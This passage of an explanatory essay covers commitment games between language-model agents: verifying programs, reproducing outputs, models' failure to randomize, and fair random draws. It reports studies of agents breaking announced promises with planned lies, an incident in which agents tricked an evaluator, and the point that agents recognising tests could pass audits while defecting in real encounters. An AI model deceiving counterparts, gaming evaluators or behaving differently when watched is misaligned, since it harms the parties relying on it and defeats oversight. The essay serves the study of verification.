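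The game provides a rare measurement of how often models interpret the same condition differently. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with GPT-5.6 Sol on 79 of the 81 decisions and with Claude Fable 5 on 78. In each of the five disputed decisions, one of the newer models disagreed with the other two models about a borderline case, such as whether a strategy that shares with kind-sounding players is subsidizing takers and so deserves punishment.

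Such disagreements are costly for the player who loses its share. Glass assumes that players value money less the more they have, so with $60 at stake, that player loses about five times as much value as the other gains. Glass doesn't count how many decisions were mistaken, and for borderline texts the right reading isn't obvious.

A model can also fail to read at all. A safety filter on Claude Fable 5 blocked eight of its decisions, all involving the same harmless text, and Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. A player who relies on a model to carry out a commitment has to decide how to treat a refusal, just as someone writing a FairBot has to decide how to treat a crashed simulation.

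Glass also simulated 2,000 populations with random starting mixtures of the nine strategies. About 80 percent ended with strategies that either punish unconditional sharers or don't protect them, and the unconditional sharers died out. In the rest, a strategy that defends unconditional sharers survived, and so did the sharers. Total welfare differed by only 0.3 percent between the two outcomes. The two groups of enforcers would therefore lose far more by punishing each other than either could gain by winning the dispute.

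### Promises that nothing carries out

Language models can also tell each other what they will do. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, studied this with groups of five agents. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced an action to the others, and then chose its real action. The announcements were not binding. The agents played six games for ten rounds at a time, with 20 trials in each of 126 conditions.

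When all five agents ran on the same model, the share of broken announcements depended heavily on the game:

| Model | Released | Lowest share broken | Highest share broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 15.3% (Weakest Link) | 96.7% (Diner's Dilemma) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 10.2% (Tragedy of the Commons) | 98.6% (El Farol Bar) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0% (Weakest Link) | 61.9% (Volunteer's Dilemma) |

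Shi and colleagues summarize this as a range from 0 to 98.6 percent "for the same model", but the two figures come from different models. Both models still have a wide range. In Weakest Link, everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, so an agent has reason to want others to believe its announcement and to do what it announced. In the Diner's Dilemma, five people split a bill, and each does better by ordering the expensive meal whatever the others do.

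In the conditions with the most broken announcements, the private plan already contained the lie more than 90 percent of the time. GPT-5.2 was an exception in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where everyone loses unless one player makes a sacrifice. It had planned only 4.5 percent of its broken announcements in that game. Shi and colleagues caution that a written plan may not reflect what determines a model's choice.

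Agents sometimes broke their announcements without hurting anyone. In the Diner's Dilemma, groups of Llama agents announced the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one. Each got a payoff of 2.99, close to the maximum of 3 for a group whose members all order the same meal. GPT-5.2 agents broke their announcements about as often, but they ordered the expensive meal and got 2 each.

The harm appeared in groups that mixed models with different behavior. Llama tended to order the cheap meal when the others announced it, while GPT-5.2 and Claude ordered the expensive one whatever Llama announced. A single Llama agent averaged 0.82 in a group with four GPT-5.2 agents, which averaged 2.37. With four Claude agents, it got 0.02 and they got 2.62. Letting the Llama agent announce last, after it had heard the others' announcements, made things worse.

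Honesty didn't lead to cooperation either. When one Claude agent played with four GPT-5.2 agents, nearly all of them announced the cheap meal in the first round and ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round they announced the expensive meal truthfully, and their trust in each other rose from about 1.3 to about 4 on a five-point scale, but their payoffs stayed at 2.

The incentives would change if each agent's order automatically followed a published rule such as "cheap if every other rule orders cheap when I do, otherwise expensive". An agent that switched to the expensive meal would then make the others switch too, and would get 2 instead of 3. The announcements in the experiment had no such effect within the round, so agents could only respond later. The study doesn't report whether they deliberately randomized or punished agents that had kept their word.

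The comparison between executed and announced commitments is still indirect, because Glass's model judged texts that someone else had written, whereas Shi and colleagues' agents made their own choices, in different games with different payoffs. A direct test would have the same models play the same game twice, once with announcements and once with rules that a separate system carries out.

### How far behind the frontier the evidence is

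All the models that wrote programs in these studies predate GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, scores GPT-4 from March 2023 at about 126 on its capabilities index, GPT-5 at 150, and GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, at 167. The gain since GPT-5 is therefore roughly 70 percent of the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are the only models here from the middle of 2026, and they only judged texts. In the newest work on program games, by Duclaux and colleagues, language models write proofs and eight fixed programs play the games.

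The strongest current models would almost certainly make fewer errors in reading code, and probably fewer in writing it, but they wouldn't necessarily cooperate more. Glass cites a 2026 benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues in which models that reasoned better were more likely to defect in one-shot games, and suggests this may be partly because they couldn't see their opponent's strategy. Duclaux and colleagues mention reports that suggest the opposite. In OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, AI agents worked together to trick an evaluator, and some ended their own runs to obtain information for others, which seemed to be against their individual interest. Those agents were not playing through programs that committed them to anything, so the theory of program equilibrium doesn't explain why they cooperated.

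## Verifying an AI system's program and its dice

The agents in Shi and colleagues' experiments could announce one action and take another. Suppose player 1 instead submits the forgiving program from the giving game and tells player 2: "I will retaliate with probability 0.4 if your code defects." The promise deters player 2 only if player 2 can check five things:

1. Player 1 will run the program it has shown.
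2. Nobody can swap the program or override its output.
3. Player 2 can read the program or run it.
4. The random draw is fair.
5. The program uses the draw as promised.

Player 1 may want to punish more or less often than it promised. In the giving game, it gains 1 by withholding its gift, so it would like to punish more often. When punishing costs money, as when Alice walks away from a robot that would have earned her some, the punisher would rather not do it.

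### Which program is running

A short script is easy to identify. Player 1 publishes its text, and player 2 computes the text's hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if one character changes. Player 1 can also sign the hash with a secret key, so player 2 can later show which program player 1 signed.

An AI agent has more parts to verify, because its behaviour depends on the model's weights, the prompt, the sampling settings and the tools it can call. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) proposes a signed certificate that lists the model, its version and a hash of every tool. An agent that adds or changes a tool no longer matches its certificate and loses access. Checking a chain of five signatures took 0.16 milliseconds in Zhou's tests. If a tool's code is secret, however, the certificate covers only its public description, and the owner can change what the tool does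 without changing the description.

A certificate also doesn't show that the certified program produced a given answer. An agent could hold a valid certificate, run a different model and sign that model's output.

Hardware attestation lets Player 2 verify the program without seeing the weights or repeating the computation. A processor with a sealed-off area loads the program, computes its hash, and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. Player 2 checks the signature and compares the hash with the published one, but it has to trust the manufacturer and the seal. Intel, ARM and NVIDIA chips have such features, but Zhou notes that most commercial model services don't offer them. Zhou's own experiments rely on rerunning the model.

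A proof of inference is a mathematical proof that a particular model produces a particular output from a particular input, so the verifier doesn't have to trust the hardware. A zero-knowledge version also reveals nothing about the weights. These proofs are slow to make. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a system that needs 44 minutes per token (a word or piece of a word) for a model with 7 billion parameters. Another needs about 13 minutes for each pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, or more than 18 days for an answer of 2,000 tokens. A commitment might need only one token, "cooperate" or "defect", and 13 minutes could be acceptable. But the model then couldn't reason in writing before answering, and the models people use as agents are usually much larger.

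### Keeping the output from being overridden

Attestation and proofs verify a program's computation, but they don't ensure that a player follows its output. Player 1 could receive "cooperate" from an attested program and defect anyway, so the program has to control what is at stake. In the giving game, both players could deposit their gifts in a smart contract that delivers or returns each gift according to the programs' outputs. Many computers run the contract and agree on the result, so no single operator can override it. Player 2 still has to check that player 1 didn't keep a key for replacing the contract.

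Operators of AI systems have good reasons to want an emergency stop. The contract can include one if triggering it delivers player 1's gift, because player 1 then never gains by triggering it.

### How well a model's output repeats

Player 2 or an auditor can also check a model by rerunning it. A language model scores every possible next token, and a sampler uses random numbers to pick one. A seed, the number that starts the random number generator, determines those numbers, so the same model with the same input and seed should give the same output.

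In practice, computers round their results, and the rounding depends on the order of the calculations, which can change with the number of requests a server is handling. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which a large model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always taking the highest-scoring token, and produced 80 different outputs. Measured rates vary widely:

| Test | Conditions | Result |
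|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and colleagues | Three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, shared seed | Over 98% of tokens match |
| *EigenAI* (2026) | 10,000 runs on two machines with the same type of graphics chip | All runs identical |
| *CoRun* (2026) | Three models, 32 prompts each, run alone and in a batch of 32, up to 8 tokens | All outputs identical |
| Zhou | Nine commercial and open models through online services, no random sampling | Average character match from 0.17 to 0.99 |

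The two perfect results come from developers testing their own systems. In the *EigenAI* test, a different type of chip produced slightly different scores, so the system's designers want a separate group of verifiers for each type of chip. Zhou's figures are closer to what an outsider would see today. Claude Haiku 4.5 nearly always reproduced its earlier answers, while Kimi K2.5 matched its own in only about a sixth of the characters.

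A 98 percent match rate is more useful for auditing an output than for predicting one. Karvonen and colleagues' verifier receives the finished output and checks each token given the ones before it, so one mismatch doesn't affect the next check. It measures how far the reported token's score, including the random part, falls below the score of the token the verifier would have picked. A player who wants to know the output in advance has to generate it, and after one mismatch the rest of the text can diverge. If 2 percent of tokens mismatched independently, a predicted text would have an even chance of containing a mismatch after about 35 tokens. Many mismatches may not affect the final decision, but nobody in these studies measured how often they do.

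The audit detected a wrong seed within 100 to 500 tokens on the two 8-billion-parameter models, but it was weaker against rare tampering. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a sampler that, one time in a hundred, ignored the model's scores and picked at random from the top two tokens. Their standard test failed to detect this on the 30-billion-parameter model when the test also had to allow for differences between chips. A statistic that gave more weight to large deviations detected it better. An operator who overrides one decision in a hundred would be about as hard to detect.

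An operator who chooses the random seed can try several and keep the one whose output they like, and every later replay will still match. The seed therefore has to come from a draw that the operator doesn't control.

### Who can run the program, and at what cost

All of this requires access to the weights. Anyone can replay an open model, but only the provider or an auditor it trusts can replay a closed one. Duclaux and colleagues give the example of a deployed model that others can query without seeing its weights. A player who queries it learns how the public version answers, but not whether the same version will act for the opponent. Versions can differ a lot. Karvonen and colleagues report that when some companies served Kimi K2, its tool use was only 61 to 72 percent similar to that of a reference version.

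Running a large model is also slower than running a script. In Zhou's tests, a team of five agents took about 60 seconds to make seven tool calls, or about 8.5 seconds per call. An ε-grounded FairBot with ε = 0.05 makes 19 nested simulations on average. If each simulation took one model call at that speed, the average chain would take nearly three minutes, and about one chain in a hundred would take 13 minutes or more. Auditing is faster, since a model processes a finished text three to five times as fast as it generates one.

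### Asking a model to randomize

If Player 1 simply prompted a model to retaliate 40 percent of the time, the model would almost never retaliate.

In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked models to answer "1" with a stated probability and "0" otherwise. When the stated probability was 45 percent, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "1" in 2 of 100 separate calls. All eight models they tested almost always gave whichever answer was supposed to be more likely. Raising Gemini's temperature to the maximum, which makes sampling more random, had essentially no effect.

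Foster (2026) repeated the test on six newer models in *Do Language Models Mix?*, using nine probabilities from 1 to 99 percent. When the models reasoned first, their choices were off by 15.5 to 18.7 percentage points on average. This was no better than always picking the likelier action and splitting evenly at 50 percent, which would be off by 15.4 points. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash never chose the less likely action when the probabilities were unequal.

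The theory's random choices all suffer from this:

- A retaliation probability of 0.4 becomes 0, so an unconditional defector in the giving game gets 4.
- A probability of 0.6 becomes 1, so two copies lose the forgiveness that keeps a misreading from spreading.
- A grounding probability of 0.05 becomes 0. Two such models that simulate each other never stop.

Showing a model its earlier choices replaces one pattern with another. When Foster asked for one action a third of the time, Gemma 4 chose it exactly three times in 44 of 48 ten-choice sequences, whereas independent draws would produce exactly three in about 12. If that action is retaliation, an opponent who keeps count can tell when the quota is used up and then defect without being punished.

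An opponent who looks for such patterns can exploit them. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, told models to guard four servers by inspecting one at random. If a model chose evenly, an attacker who always attacked the least inspected server would succeed 75 percent of the time. Against three Gemini models, that attacker would have succeeded 97 to 99.9 percent of the time. Versions of two open models that had not yet been trained as assistants came much closer to choosing evenly.

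### Giving the model an outside random number

In Foster's experiment, a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1 reduced the average error to between 0.9 and 3.0 points. Perfect randomizers would show errors of 1.3 to 2.5 points with the same number of trials, so the remaining error is mostly due to chance. All six models used the tool for nearly every decision when they had a stated probability to follow.

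The models used the random-number tool less in a game where an opponent can exploit predictable play. Gemma 4 drew a number in 98 percent of decisions when its two winning combinations paid the same. When one paid two or four times as much as the other, it drew in only 7 percent and mostly chose the larger prize. Even with the tool available, an opponent could gain 4 to 14 percent over its equilibrium payoff against four of the six models. A test showing that a model can randomize therefore doesn't show that it will do so when the payoffs are uneven.

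The source of the random numbers also matters. Gu and colleagues let Gemini models write and run code to draw numbers. The models called a standard random function, but the environment appeared to restart it with the same seed every time, so the results repeated. Telling the models to use the current time as the seed helped, though Gemini 2.5 didn't always do it. A clock is also a poor source for a commitment, because an agent can influence the result by choosing when to act.

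Models follow required probabilities better when they are given a random number. Gu and colleagues put one in the prompt, and all but the smallest models they tested correctly converted it into a choice with the required probabilities. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) instead has the model write a random string and derive its answer from it. This may help a model that is trying to be random, but it doesn't protect player 2 from a model that chooses the string to produce a particular answer.

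### A draw that neither side controls

Two players who don't trust each other can make a fair draw without a third party by a commit-and-reveal protocol. Suppose they want a coin that lands on "retaliate" 40 percent of the time:

1. Player 1 secretly picks a digit, say 7, and a long random string. It publishes the hash of the two together.
2. Player 2 picks a digit, say 5, and sends it openly.
3. Player 1 reveals the 7 and the string. Player 2 recomputes the hash and checks that it matches.
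4. Both add the digits and keep the last digit of the sum. Here 7 + 5 = 12, which gives 2. The digits 0 to 3 mean "retaliate" and 4 to 9 mean "spare", so player 1's program retaliates if player 2's code defects.

If either player picks a digit at random, all ten results are equally likely, whatever the other does. Player 1 can't change its 7 after seeing the 5, because the hash would no longer match. Player 2 can't work out the 7 from the hash, because it would have to guess the string as well. If player 1 hashed the digit alone, player 2 could find it by computing the hashes of all ten digits.

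Player 1 learns the result before player 2 and can refuse to reveal its digit if it doesn't like the result. If the players then started again, one refusal would raise the chance of retaliation from 40 to 64 percent. Player 1 prefers to retaliate in the giving game, so a refusal there has to count as "spare".

Both players have to fix their programs before the draw, and player 2's move has to be final before player 1 reveals its digit. If player 2 could still change its move after learning the result, it would defect whenever the result was "spare" and raise its average payoff from 3 to 3.6.

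A verifiable random function does the same job without a reply from the other player at the time of the draw. Player 1 publishes a public key and keeps the matching secret key. For any input, the secret key produces one random-looking output and a proof, which anyone with the public key can use to check that no other output was possible. Some blockchains use such functions to choose who adds the next block.

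The input must be something player 1 can't choose, such as a hash of both programs combined with a number from player 2. If player 1 could try ten inputs, it would have a more than 99 percent chance of finding at least one that means "retaliate". For the same reason, player 1 has to publish its key before it knows the input.

One agreed seed is enough for a whole chain of simulations, because a pseudorandom generator can expand it into as many numbers as the programs need. The same seed can also produce the shared sequence that the correlated πBots need to punish together.

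Sometimes a player should reveal its random draw early. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* suggests that Bob might make his robot easier to analyse when he wants Alice's trust. If he fixes and publishes the robot's seed before she inspects it, she can replay the actual draw, and they can make the trade they lose when she can learn only the probabilities. A punisher should instead keep its draw secret until the opponent has moved.

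### Checking that the program obeyed the draw

Watching how often player 1 retaliates is a weak check. Player 2 would need to see about 240 defections to tell a retaliation rate of 0.4 from one of 0.3, with a 5 percent chance of error either way. If player 1 has published its script and the players keep a record of the random draw, player 2 can rerun the script on that draw, and a single mismatch between its output and player 1's action proves a violation.

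A model with a random number tool needs a stricter record. Foster's prompt allowed up to four draws per decision and let the model use them as it liked. A model that was supposed to retaliate 40 percent of the time could do so 87 percent of the time by drawing until it got a number that allowed it. The frequencies in Foster's stated-probability task don't suggest that this happened, but player 2 would want a rule set in advance, such as "one draw, and retaliate if it is below 0.4".

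### A script or a prompt

Player 1 can use a language model in two ways. The model can write a short script that it then cannot alter, or it can decide afresh from a prompt in every encounter. Most of the theory carries over to the script, provided that the script controls the outcome and gets its random numbers from a draw like the one above:

| Result from the theory | Fixed script | Model deciding from a prompt |
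|---|---|---|
| Recognizing a copy by its text | Compare the hashes | Weights, prompt, settings and tools must all match |
| Ending a chain by grounding with probability ε | Holds | Fails if the model randomizes in text |
| Retaliating with probability 0.4 | Holds | Close, if the model uses an outside draw |
| Acting the same in a simulation as in the real game | Holds if the script sees only the code and the random numbers | Depends on what else the model can see |
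| Proving cooperation, as DUPOC does | Possible for simple scripts | Out of reach for now |

Correlated πBots treat any simulated program that reads private random numbers as a possible deviator. A model that samples its tokens reads such numbers at every step, so the πBots would flag every answer it gives. To avoid this, the model's seed would have to come from the shared sequence, and its output would have to be exactly reproducible, as it was in the *EigenAI* and *CoRun* tests.

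Zhu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *GenCoord*, built a working system close to the script design. Two agents in Minecraft each know something that the other needs. For each agent, a language model writes a short plan stating what the agent will do and what it asks of its partner. Fixed code then confirms that the plans are compatible, carries them out, and verifies each handover by checking the agents' inventories. Small models with 0.8 billion parameters completed as many tasks this way as with free conversation, and the median time to reach an agreement fell by 68 percent.

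The agents had no reason to cheat, and the system doesn't punish or randomize. Zhu and colleagues check whether the agents kept their agreement separately from whether the task succeeded, because agents can faithfully carry out the wrong plan. Likewise, verifying a punishing script shows only that it ran as written. Its author may still have set *r* too low or written a program for extortion.

A script has trouble with opponents that are hard to run or that are written in ordinary prose. Player 1 could have the script call a model only to judge whether the opponent would defect, while fixed code makes the draw and the move. The draw then stays exact, but the model's mistakes weaken deterrence. If the model errs 12 percent of the time in either direction, roughly the error rate of the best model in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's test, the lowest *r* that deters defection in the giving game rises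 from 0.35 to about 0.46, so the promised 0.4 would no longer be enough.

This mixed design still looks better than a prompt alone, because an outsider can check every part exactly except the model's judgment, and can replay that judgment if the model is open. The parts of the design exist separately, but none of these studies combines them into a commitment to punish.

### Models that recognize a test

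Programs in the theory can't distinguish a simulation from the real game, but a model may have clues, such as the date, an empty account or the style of the request. In OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, the agents that tried to trick an evaluator evidently took into account that they were being evaluated.

Auditing an agent by sampling its behavior is unreliable if the agent can recognize the checks. Zhou calculates, with 99 percent confidence, that an agent which passes 50 random replay checks behaves differently from its declared model on at most 8.9 percent of prompts, or 2.3 percent if it passes 200. The calculation assumes that the checks come from the same mix of prompts as the agent's real work. An agent that can tell them apart can pass all 200 checks and still break its promise in every real encounter. Replaying records of real encounters avoids this problem, but it detects violations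 only after they happen.

Player 2 could instead have the model answer the same input 20 times with separate random numbers, then use a joint draw to decide which answer counts. Player 2 reads the other 19 before the chosen answer takes effect, and cancels the deal if any of them defects. If something in the input makes the model defect, it defects in all 20 runs and player 2 sees it. A model that defects at random has the best chance of getting a defection past player 2 if it defects 5 percent of the time, and even then it succeeds in only 1.9 percent of encounters. The studies above don't test this proposal. It takes 20 times as much computation, and it works only for decisions that the model can make without first acting on the outside world, because actions such as sending a payment can't be repeated 20 times as a test.
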